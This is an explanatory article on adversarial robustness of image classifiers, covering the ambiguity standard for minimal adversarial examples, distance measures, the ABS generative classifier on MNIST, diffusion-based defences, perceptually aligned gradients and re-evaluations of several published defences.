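In the table, x is exactly as far from the corner model's boundary as from the matched model's. The corner model also makes no errors on data in which z₂ is always 0. But the nearest point where its answer switches differs from x only in z₂, so people are as sure of "yes" there as they are at x. Comparing d(x) with ε*(x) would not reveal this problem, so someone has to look at the adversarial example itself, as the ambiguity standard requires.

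*Mathematical theory of deep learning* makes this precise for linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin. Let m be the model's distance to its boundary, h the distance to people's boundary, and θ the angle between the two sets of weights. Moving just past the model's boundary by the shortest route gives a picture that the model gets wrong and people still label as before whenever

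h > m × |cos θ|

For the over-sensitive model, h is 2, m is 0.63 and cos θ is 0.32, so the right-hand side is 0.2. As the two boundaries differ more in direction, cos θ gets smaller, so a model can err before people change their answer even if m is larger than h.

### The rest of the boundary

A minimal adversarial example is one point on a boundary that may be very large. Suppose the corner model switched at z₂ = −2.5 instead of −1.99. The switching point nearest to (2, 0) would then be (0, 0), where people are evenly divided, so the model would pass. But it would still change its answer at (2, −2.5), where 98% of people say "yes". A search for the minimum would miss that point because it is slightly farther away.

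Testing more pictures can expose the fault. For example, the nearest switching point to (5, 0) is (5, −2.5), which people label without hesitation. However, the model would pass on every test picture if they all had z₂ = 0 and z₁ between −2.5 and 2.5, because the standard covers only the parts of the boundary that are nearest to some test picture.

The same limit applies to adversarial training, whose objective covers only pictures within the budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built pictures to make pairs of robust ImageNet models disagree, without keeping the pictures close to any photograph. People mostly agreed with one another about these pictures, but each targeted model matched people's choices no better than chance.

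Some pictures lie even farther out, and people would put them in no class at all. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a class with more than 90% confidence. They found that even the most robust networks classify vast numbers of inputs with high confidence that people would reject. A model could meet the ambiguity standard on every test digit and still classify such noise with high confidence.

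### When people see neither class

A region where people recognise nothing may lie between two classes. Suppose people in the example answer "neither" whenever z₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5. They stop answering "yes" at a distance of 1.5 from (2, 0) but don't answer "no" until 2.5. ε*(x) is now 2.5 because its definition skips the garbage class.

To agree with people on every picture they assign to a class, a classifier that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to switch answers somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5, and any point in that gap works. By the argument's premises, such a classifier is good. But its minimal adversarial examples look like neither class, whereas the standard requires pictures that could belong to either.

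How much this matters depends on the classes. Closing the open top of a 4 gradually turns it into a 9, and the stages in between still look like handwriting. There is no equally natural series between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck, and averaging the two produces what looks like a double exposure. Pictures between very different classes may also lose all their content and become uniform grey.

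Schott and colleagues proposed their standard for MNIST, where it is most plausible. For varied photographs, a fairer version would also accept minimal adversarial examples in which people can no longer recognise anything. But a model could more easily meet that version for the wrong reason, because any attack that had to add enough noise to ruin the picture would count in the model's favour.

### Would a better measure of distance help?

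Much of the difficulty comes from measuring perturbations pixel by pixel. Goodfellow added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 and compared the result with the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. The noisy 4 is still plainly a 4, so the noise should be smaller than a change of class under a good measure.

| Measure | Closest digits of different classes | Harmless noise on a 4 |
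| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 63 | 784 |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 19.9 | 116.0 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Only L∞ puts the two in the right order. Goodfellow acknowledges that the comparison favours L∞ because the noise is spread evenly over every pixel. L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

In photographs too, two changes of the same size can differ in whether they alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19, while random noise of that size did not change what the picture showed. A model that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that is free to react to any of them may react to meaningless noise. When the distance measure ranks changes differently from people, a budget below ε*(x) allows a model to be over-sensitive, and a budget above it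 requires the model to be over-invariant.

Could someone build a measure that always respects human labels? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same human label than to any picture with a different one. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because each can be turned into the other:

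- Given an aligned measure, keep one labelled reference picture per class. For a new picture, find the closest reference and copy its label. The reference from the correct class is always closer than the others, so this simple procedure never makes a mistake. Ten labelled digits would be enough to read all of MNIST.
- Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two pictures to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This measure is aligned by construction.

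So we can't expect to find an aligned measure first and then use it to make classification easy. But the definition is stricter than a test of robustness needs. In the two-number example with the sharp rule, the points (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) have different human labels and are 0.2 apart, while (0.1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same label and are 1.9 apart. Any ordinary norm therefore fails the definition, and so does a measure that ignores z₂, as people do. Likewise, a carelessly written 4 can look more like a nearby 9 than like a neat 4, so even a measure that perfectly captured how similar pictures look to people would not be aligned.

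The ambiguity standard needs only a distance measure under which meaningless changes don't count as large or meaningful ones as small, at least near the test pictures. The proof doesn't rule out such a measure. Schott and colleagues argue that a model robust under the true, unknown perceptual distance should also be robust under the norms, so they tested L0, L2 and L∞ together instead of relying on one.

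### If people change their answer too, is the picture still adversarial?

Elsayed and colleagues' working rule is that the human label of the original picture stays the correct answer. This rule fails for the models that the ambiguity standard is meant to reward. Suppose the smallest change that switches a model's answer for a 4 produces a picture that people find halfway to a 9. Just past that point, the model outputs 9 and most people may say 9 as well, but the rule still counts the model's answer as an error.

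Such a picture counts as an adversarial example under some researchers' definitions but not others. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "sensitivity adversarial example" for any picture within the budget that changes the model's output, whatever people now see. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* also requires that people give the altered picture the same label as the original, and that this label is a real class. *SoK* (2024) compares the model's answer with the true label of the altered picture, and that label may be ⊥. The table applies the three definitions to a 4 that someone has altered until the model outputs 9.

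| What people now see | The model's output changed | The model is wrong and the human label stayed the same | The model is wrong about the altered picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 4 | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |
| A 9 | adversarial | not adversarial | not adversarial |
| No digit | adversarial | not adversarial | adversarial |

If people are evenly split on a picture, only the definition based on the model's output clearly determines whether it is an adversarial example. A search algorithm can also apply that definition without help, while the others need a person to label every candidate picture, which Goodfellow notes would be slow and expensive. Calling minimal adversarial examples a model's "smallest errors" is therefore slightly imprecise, because they would not be errors if the model agreed perfectly with people.

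The choice of definition also affects scores. In the two-number example, a perfect model answers "yes" exactly when z₁ is positive. Starting from (2, 0) with a budget of 2.5, an attacker can reach (−0.5, 0), where this model correctly answers "no". A robust-accuracy test counts that as a failure because the answer differs from the original "yes". The over-invariant model wrongly answers "yes" at the same point, and the test counts that as a success.

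Goodfellow's remedy is to use the largest budget that preserves the class of every picture. That budget must stay below the smallest ε*(x) in the test set, so a few naturally similar pictures limit it for all the others. Schott and colleagues used an L2 threshold of 1.5 for MNIST. The closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart, so the picture midway between them is within 1.5 of both, and no model can keep the correct label for both digits everywhere within that budget.

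## Has any model met this standard?

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which Schott and colleagues built for MNIST in 2018, has come closest to this standard. It classified 99.0% of unaltered digits correctly, and many of its minimal adversarial examples look like a cross between two digits. However, its designers judged this resemblance by eye, and a first attempt to apply the method to photographs failed. Adversarial training has made photograph classifiers much harder to fool, but some of their minimal adversarial examples still plainly show the original object.

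### How ABS classifies a digit

An ordinary classifier learns to tell classes apart and can ignore everything else in a picture. ABS is a generative classifier, which learns what the pictures in each class look like and picks the class under which the input is most probable. It relies on Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of label y given the picture x, p(x | y) is the probability of that picture among all pictures of class y, and p(y) is how common the class is.

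ABS estimates p(x | y) with ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each has an encoder network that compresses a picture into a code of eight numbers and a decoder network that turns a code back into a picture. The autoencoder for 4s trains only on 4s, so its decoder learns to produce 4s in different handwriting.

Given a new picture x, ABS does the following for each digit c:

1. Try 8,000 random codes and keep the one with the best score.
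2. Improve that code with 50 gradient steps.
3. Record the final score.

The score of a code z is, up to a constant,

−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z)

where G_c(z) is the picture that the decoder for digit c makes from z, and σ is a fixed number. The first term penalises the squared L2 distance between the generated digit and the input. K(z) grows with the squared length of z, so it penalises codes unlike those of normal digits. ABS outputs the digit with the highest final score.

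ABS uses the encoders only in training. An encoder is itself a neural network, so a small perturbation could make it return a bad code. Schott and colleagues therefore replaced it with the search. The search takes a lot of computation, because ABS has to compare each input with 80,000 generated digits before the gradient steps begin.

ABS is also meant to give low confidence on pictures that show no digit. The usual way of turning scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores, so one digit can get a probability near 100% even when all ten fit badly. ABS adds a small constant to each exponentiated score before dividing by the total. When every digit fits badly, the constants are much larger than the exponentiated scores, so each digit gets about 10%.

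To test this, they started from random noise and adjusted it until a model was at least 90% confident that it was a chosen digit. This produced unrecognisable pictures for the undefended network and the one Mądry and colleagues trained. ABS never reached that confidence on images far from real digits. The added constant can't fully explain this, because it made no difference to ordinary networks.

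### Why its scores change gradually

The squared distance in the score comes from an assumption that real digits differ from generated ones by Gaussian noise. This distance also limits how quickly a perturbation can change the answer.

Suppose a handwritten 4 is 3 units (in L2) from the closest picture that the decoder for 4s can make, and 5 units from the closest that the decoder for 9s can make. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out K(z). A perturbation of size ε can lengthen the first distance by at most ε and shorten the second by at most ε. ABS can't switch from 4 to 9 until 3 + ε reaches 5 − ε, so every perturbation smaller than 1 is harmless. In general, if d_y is the distance for the correct class and d_c the distance for a rival, the guaranteed safe distance is

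(d_c − d_y) / 2

for the rival with the smallest d_c. The full bound also takes K(z) into account.

This is a worst case, in which one perturbation moves the picture directly away from the generated 4 and directly towards the generated 9. If the two generated digits stayed fixed and lay in directions at right angles, the boundary would be 1.37 units away instead of 1. This difference is one reason the average guarantee of 0.69 for ABS is so far below the distances that attacks found.

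The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the closest picture each decoder can make. Schott and colleagues did not prove this, but they argue the search gets very close because it covers only eight dimensions and starts from thousands of samples.

The score formula also explains why ABS's errors tend to look meaningful. For a given 4, the lead of class 4 over class 9 shrinks fastest when the picture moves in the direction

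G₉(z₉) − G₄(z₄)

which is the best-fitting 9 minus the best-fitting 4. Where those two generated digits agree, the difference is zero, so changing those pixels doesn't help the attacker. The remaining pixels are strokes that one digit has and the other lacks. The most efficient L2 attack therefore draws in the missing part of the 9 and rubs out what doesn't belong, much as a person would. This works only if the decoders produce convincing pictures, which is much easier for digits than for photographs.

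### Results on MNIST

Schott and colleagues compared six models. One is the undefended network with pixels rounded to black or white, as in Binary ABS. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits and median adversarial distances, calculated from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each digit.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | L2 median | L∞ median | L0 median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
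| Undefended network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Undefended network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Mądry network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |

ABS does much better than the Mądry network under L2, with 80% accuracy at a budget of 1.5, compared with 35%. It does much worse under L∞, with 8% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, compared with 88%. The squared distance in its score adds up changes over the whole picture. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 produces an L2 change of 8.4, far more than ABS can usually withstand.

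Rounding fixes this weakness but creates another. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ change has little effect on Binary ABS until it pushes pixels across 0.5. But once a blank pixel crosses 0.5, rounding turns it into full ink, so the attacker's change of 0.5 becomes a change of 1 in the classifier's input. This helps explain why Binary ABS has a smaller L2 median than ABS (1.3 versus 2.3).

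Under L∞, the undefended network with rounding has a median of 0.34, the same as the Mądry network, so on MNIST, rounding pixel values can match the median that adversarial training achieves. At a budget of 0.3, however, the rounding network is 64% accurate and the Mądry network 88%, because the latter's accuracy drops steeply just past 0.3. That drop is also why the Mądry network's lead over Binary ABS depends on the threshold.

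### No boundary is best under every norm

In their preprint, Schott and colleagues wrote that the Mądry network "overfits" to L∞. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the network had done exactly what it was trained to do. They proved that the decision boundary farthest from the data under one norm can be close to the data under another.

Their proof uses two classes that lie on two spheres with the same centre. If the radii are 1 and 3 and the space has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, the best boundary under L2 is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 unit from both classes. The best boundary under L∞ has a different shape and, by their formula, comes within 0.1 of the inner sphere in L2. This is because an L∞ limit allows any change inside a cube, and in 784 dimensions a cube that extends 0.1 from its centre along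 each axis has corners 2.8 units from its centre. Such a cube can touch the inner sphere with one face while its corners reach the outer sphere.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the ABS models show the same trade-off, since ABS is much less robust under L∞ than under L2, and the reverse is true of Binary ABS. The published abstract by Schott and colleagues no longer uses the word "overfits".

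The theorem shows that no single boundary can be as far as possible from the data under every norm, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that meets the ambiguity standard under every norm. If a classifier agreed with people on every input, its minimal adversarial examples would lie on people's boundary whichever norm the attacker used, even if another classifier's boundary were farther from the data.

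The trade-off can be less severe than it is for ABS. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained MNIST networks against several norms at once. The best kept 62.7% accuracy under a standard L∞ attack and 72.4% under Boundary Attack in L2, where ABS had 83%. So an ordinary network can come fairly close to ABS under L2 and far surpass it under L∞. These figures don't show whether the network's minimal adversarial examples look ambiguous, which the standard also requires.

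### How good is the evidence for ABS?

The case that ABS meets the standard depends on whether the attacks found its minimal adversarial examples and whether those examples look ambiguous.

Schott and colleagues picked a random digit from each class and displayed the smallest L2 adversarial example that any attack had found. They also displayed random samples from each quarter of the range of perturbation sizes, which guards against showing only the most flattering cases. They describe the ABS examples as close to the perceptual boundary, but elsewhere they say only that this holds for "most" examples or that the changes are "often" meaningful. The preprint reports no experiment in which volunteers labelled the pictures or rated how sure they were. Later experiments showed people digits made to expose disagreements between ABS and other models, but those pictures were not minimal adversarial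 examples.

The second claim is harder to check because ABS runs a search for every input, which prevents the usual backward pass. Most of the gradient attacks therefore had to estimate gradients by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the scores changed. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage, so they designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the best-fitting rival class, moves the picture 1% of the way towards that class's generated digit, and repeats until the classification changes. It then searches back towards the original for the smallest change that still fools ABS.

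The attacks gave similar results for ABS. The median L2 distance was 2.4 with DeepFool on estimated gradients, 2.6 with Boundary Attack and 2.7 with Latent Descent. Taking the smallest perturbation found for each digit gave a median of 2.3. This agreement is some evidence that much smaller adversarial perturbations would not have been easy to find. For Binary ABS, Boundary Attack gave 6.0 and DeepFool 1.4, so relying on Boundary Attack alone would have made that model look more than four times as robust as it was.

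The 2019 comparison of multi-norm training copies the ABS figures from the original tests and labels them upper bounds, so it doesn't test ABS again. A future attack could avoid estimating gradients, because once the search has found the best codes, the difference between the two generated digits gives the direction in which to change the image.

### Generative classifiers on photographs

In a preliminary trial on photographs from CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Binary ABS does not help with such photographs because its rounding step only suits greyscale pictures, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes. Schott and colleagues suggested that better generative models, such as flow-based ones, might improve on ABS. A flow-based model transforms pictures into codes by reversible steps, so it can calculate a picture's probability exactly,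 whereas ABS only estimates a lower bound.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues tested flow-based classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained only to model the pictures in each class reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST and 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Changes to the training raised these figures to 99.3% and 84.0%.

The low CIFAR-10 figure follows from the training objective. A generative model learns by making its training pictures as probable as possible, which amounts to describing them in as few bits as possible. Knowing which of ten classes a picture belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits, while the whole picture takes on the order of 10,000. A model can therefore learn to describe photographs very well while learning almost nothing about their labels.

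These generative models were not robust either, even on MNIST. Within an L2 budget of 1.5, Boundary Attack fooled two flow-based classifiers on 80% and 82% of digits, whereas ABS kept 83% accuracy under the same attack. Fetaya and colleagues then added a detector that rejects improbable pictures, and modified the attack to get past it. The modified attack failed on every MNIST digit but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture within an L2 budget of only 0.13.

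To find out why, they blended pairs of real pictures from different classes. On MNIST, the models gave the blends a much lower probability than real digits. On CIFAR-10, the models rated the blends more probable than real photographs and classified them with high confidence. Boundary Attack searches through this region between classes, so the detector blocks it on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Such blends look like double exposures to people, so the CIFAR-10 models were confident on the kind of picture for which the standard calls for low confidence.

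Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect generative model need not be robust. In their example, a thin shell surrounds a ball in a high-dimensional space. The ball contains 1% of class A and 0.1% of class B. The other 99% of A is in the shell, and the rest of B is far away. If the classes are equally common, a point in the ball is ten times as likely to belong to A as to B.

Suppose a model gets everything right except that it spreads class A evenly over the ball and the shell together. If the ball has a radius of 1, the shell is 0.1 thick and the space has 100 dimensions, the ball takes up 0.007% of that volume. The model therefore puts 0.007% of class A in the ball instead of 1%, and wrongly labels points there as B. This mistake affects hardly any of the data, but every point in the shell is within 0.1 of the ball, so an attacker can make the model misclassify nearly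 all of class A, which is half the data. The model also assigns the attacked points a higher probability than the originals.

Other kinds of generative classifier have had mixed results. An energy-based model assigns each picture an energy, a number that is low for pictures like those in the training data. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) classified CIFAR-10 pictures by choosing the class with the lowest energy. The model was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues once the L∞ budget exceeded 13 brightness steps out of 255. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 49.6%, and the attack ignored a sampling step the model ran before classifying, so stronger attacks may exist. Joint energy-based models, which train one network to classify and to generate, reach better accuracy, but in 2025 *Your Classifier Can Do More* still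 described them as far less robust than adversarially trained networks.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, made generative classifiers more practical for photographs. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise once for each class. It then picks the class with the most accurate estimate. Like ABS, this method compares how well each class accounts for the picture, but it uses one large model for all the classes.

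*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites two papers by Chen and colleagues that use this approach for robustness. The 2023 paper proposes robust classification with a single diffusion model, and the 2024 paper adds certification. Researchers have since built classifiers from other image generators, including the autoregressive one in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025). *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) uses a simpler method, training a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. It reports good robustness without adversarial training of the small classifier.

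Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Because the noise is random, an attack prepared against one draw of noise may fail on the next, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) removed this advantage by using the same random draws in the attack and the test. Robust accuracy fell to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet, so purification does give some protection, but much less than earlier tests had suggested. Diffusion classifiers can also use random noise, so tests of their robustness need the same precaution.

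These robustness figures don't show what the models' minimal adversarial examples look like.

### What fools adversarially trained networks?

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined minimal adversarial examples for CIFAR-10. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. For each of 100 test pictures, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then the next smallest at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 per picture.

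Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the pictures. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95% to 51% at an L2 perturbation size of 0.1, and to 2% at 0.25. The adversarially trained network's accuracy started at 91% and was still 65% at 0.5 and 36% at 1.

Some perturbations also looked more meaningful. When the adversarially trained network misclassified altered ships as cars, the ships had gained parts that looked like wheels. One of them, with a perturbation of size 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. But that was the eleventh perturbation found for the picture, so it was not the minimal adversarial example. The smallest perturbation found for a picture of a horse had a size of 1.2, and the picture still clearly showed a horse.

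Paiton and colleagues say that perturbations generally became noticeable at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one. If so, most of the adversarially trained network's minimal adversarial examples did not look altered, let alone ambiguous.

The network's wrong labels support the same conclusion. If its boundaries matched people's, the closest wrong labels for a cat should mostly be similar animals. Adversarial training instead spread the closest wrong labels over more classes for eight of the ten categories, including cats and deer. Paiton and colleagues conclude that these labels matched similarity of meaning less well after adversarial training. The effect was weaker in a larger pair of networks, where the spread grew for six categories and shrank for cats.

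As with ABS, the researchers judged the images' appearance themselves, and the networks were less robust than the current best. A vote among volunteers might change the verdict on the ship, but probably not on the horse.

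## Does a perturbation that looks meaningful prove that a model is robust?

A perturbation that looks meaningful does not prove that a model is robust, because attacks on models that are easy to fool can also produce meaningful pictures. If an attacker changes a picture enough to make a robust model assign it to another class, the result does often look like that class to people too.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

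Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed networks' loss gradients as pictures. Those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. This property is now known as perceptually aligned gradients, a name that comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

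Tsipras and colleagues also attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks with large perturbation budgets. The attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals for ordinary networks, but could often pass for images of another class for adversarially trained ones. The researchers suggest this is because adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small pixel changes that people also ignore.

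Kaur and colleagues also found the effect with randomised smoothing, so it isn't unique to adversarial training. Their attacks tended to produce a single coherent object when the smoothing used more noise, and scattered parts of one when it used less.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more precise explanation. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, while most only add static. They proved that a model's gradient lies mostly along the plausible directions exactly when static changes the model's output much less than small random changes do overall. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust training first made the networks less sensitive to static, and the gradients became more aligned. Even stronger training also made the networks less sensitive to plausible changes. Accuracy then fell steeply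 and the gradients became less aligned, so even very robust models don't always have meaningful gradients. They measured alignment with an automatic measure of similarity between the gradients and a diffusion model's output, not with human judges.

### Why the reverse doesn't follow

The condition of Srinivas and colleagues is a ratio, so it doesn't limit a model's overall sensitivity. Suppose one model's gradient has a component of 3 in a plausible direction and 1 in the direction of static, while another's has components of 300 and 100. The gradients are equally well aligned, but if the correct class has the same lead in both models, a perturbation about a hundredth as large changes the second model's answer.

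A gradient also describes the model only at one point. In the earlier two-number example, people pay attention to z₁ and ignore z₂. Suppose a model answers "yes" when z₁ − 50z₂² is positive. At (2, 0) its gradient is (1, 0), which points exactly along z₁, the number people use. An attack that starts exactly at (2, 0) and follows the gradient moves 2 units to (0, 0), where people are evenly split. But the nearest adversarial example is only 0.2 units away, near (1.99, 0.20), where people see almost no change. An attack that started slightly to one side would quickly find this closer example.

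A classifier's gradients can change even when its decision boundary stays the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function h(x) to the score of every class. The differences between the scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities, the labels and the minimal adversarial examples. But the gradient of each single score now includes the gradient of h, so an attack that maximises one score will partly change the image in ways that increase h. Kaur and colleagues maximised a single score in their main experiments because the pictures looked better than those made with the usual loss. This effect may not explain their results, but the pictures alone can't rule it out.

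In practice, encouraging aligned gradients tends to make models more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers on unaltered pictures and penalised gradients that pointed away from a chosen meaningful direction. In one version, that direction led towards a similar picture from the target class, and in another it came from a diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

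| Training | Convolutional, L2 0.5 | Convolutional, L∞ 8/255 | Transformer, L2 0.5 | Transformer, L∞ 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gradients towards a similar picture | 42.1% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 55.4% | 24.0% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training under L∞ | 56.6% | 37.6% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

The transformer withstood L2 attacks better than the adversarially trained one when the directions came from a diffusion model, but it had almost no robustness under L∞ when they pointed towards similar pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that interpretable gradients don't guarantee robustness, although its main finding is that encouraging such gradients improves robustness.

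### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a defence to support it. The defence needs no adversarial training and works as follows:

1. Make copies of the picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and give each copy random noise, a small shift and slight changes in contrast and colour.
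2. Feed all the copies into one network together.
3. Read a separate prediction from each of several layers inside the network. An attack on the final layer often leaves the predictions of earlier layers intact.
4. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class.

Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three such models. Under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The tests used 128 and 512 pictures.

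One attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain. Attacks that started from plain grey also produced recognisable objects. The same test produced only suggestive patterns with an adversarially trained model, and noise with an ordinary network.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version of this defence that the released code produces. Their attacks cut its robust accuracy from 61.8% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They averaged gradients over many random draws and made the perturbations against a simpler copy of the model, with a plain average in place of CrossMax, because both the randomness and CrossMax had been masking the gradients. When they planted adversarial examples near the test pictures, the original evaluation method found them only 60% of the time.

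These results come from 100 test pictures per dataset. They don't directly refute the 72% figure, because the larger combined model that produced it had not been released.

### The error in the first re-evaluation

The bug in the first version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues made the defence look even weaker, with robust accuracy near zero. Fort found it while trying to reproduce the attack and describes it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025). The program attacked each picture in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, and one example that Fort displays had changed by about 83/255.

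Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the 11% and 14% come from their corrected version of February 2025. Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its network, but called the result preliminary.

Zhang and colleagues still describe the defence's gradients as highly perceptually aligned. They call its use of several resolutions a promising tool for interpreting models and for generating and editing images. Within the 8/255 budget, their attack found some perturbations that were clearly interpretable, including one that changed the model's answer from cat to dog, and others that were not. The model therefore fails the ambiguity standard on at least some pictures, even though its best examples look good.

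Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the model, because they also change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two pictures attacked within the 8/255 budget and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the attacked house a road and the attacked sea a mountain, as the model had. This is the kind of evidence the ambiguity standard calls for, but it covers only two pictures. Fort also reports no answers for the unaltered versions, so it is unclear how much of the confusion the perturbations caused.

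### An earlier case

*ME-Net* (2019) reported strong robustness for a defence that deletes many of a picture's pixels at random and then reconstructs the picture. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reproduced ME-Net's main test on CIFAR-10 and found 35% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. An attack that averaged over the defence's randomness reduced robust accuracy to 15%. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

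The network inside the defence nevertheless had highly interpretable gradients. It also kept about 10% accuracy when attacked without the pixel deletion, although it had never been trained on adversarial examples. In this case, the interpretable gradients accompanied a little real robustness, but far less than the original evaluation had reported.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives interpretability some weight. It reduced another defence's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with attacks that also produced meaningful pictures. It then cited the defence's interpretability as one reason to think that a stronger attack wouldn't reduce the figure much further. Other reasons included that more steps and more starting points made little difference. A meaningful picture can therefore add to the evidence from a thorough attack, but it isn't enough without one.

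### Why large perturbations reveal little about minimal ones

Most of the impressive pictures were made by allowing far larger perturbations than those used to train or test the models. The table gives the L2 sizes that Tsipras and colleagues used.

| Pictures | Budget for training | Budget for display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet subset | 1 | 40 |

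They note that changes as large as those shown could change a picture's true class. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of size 4.7 would have to be scaled down to 7% of its size to fit the training budget. Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255 for their pear and cloud, 16 times the budget in their robustness tests. When they started from plain grey, the image had no original object to preserve.

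A large attack shows what the model treats as a strong example of the target class, not where its answer first changes, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied is of a type known for large perturbations that look meaningful, but after its smallest adversarial perturbation, a picture of a horse still plainly showed a horse.

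The way an attacker builds a perturbation also affects how it looks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made recognisable pictures by attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together. They added up perturbations at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 instead of changing the pixels directly, and used random noise and shifts during the search. Without these techniques, an attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, produced only noise. Their defence builds similar techniques into the model itself, which may partly explain why attacks on it look so natural despite its limited robustness.

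### Recognisable features in ordinary perturbations

Perturbations made against ordinary networks look like noise but aren't entirely meaningless. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 270 ImageNet networks with ten noisy copies of each picture, then averaged each picture's 2,700 perturbations into one.

Averaging works because the networks share some features, while much of the noise differs between networks. Suppose each network's perturbation contains noise ten times as strong as the shared feature. If the noise is independent across 270 networks, averaging divides it by √270, or about 16, leaving it about 0.6 times as strong as the feature.

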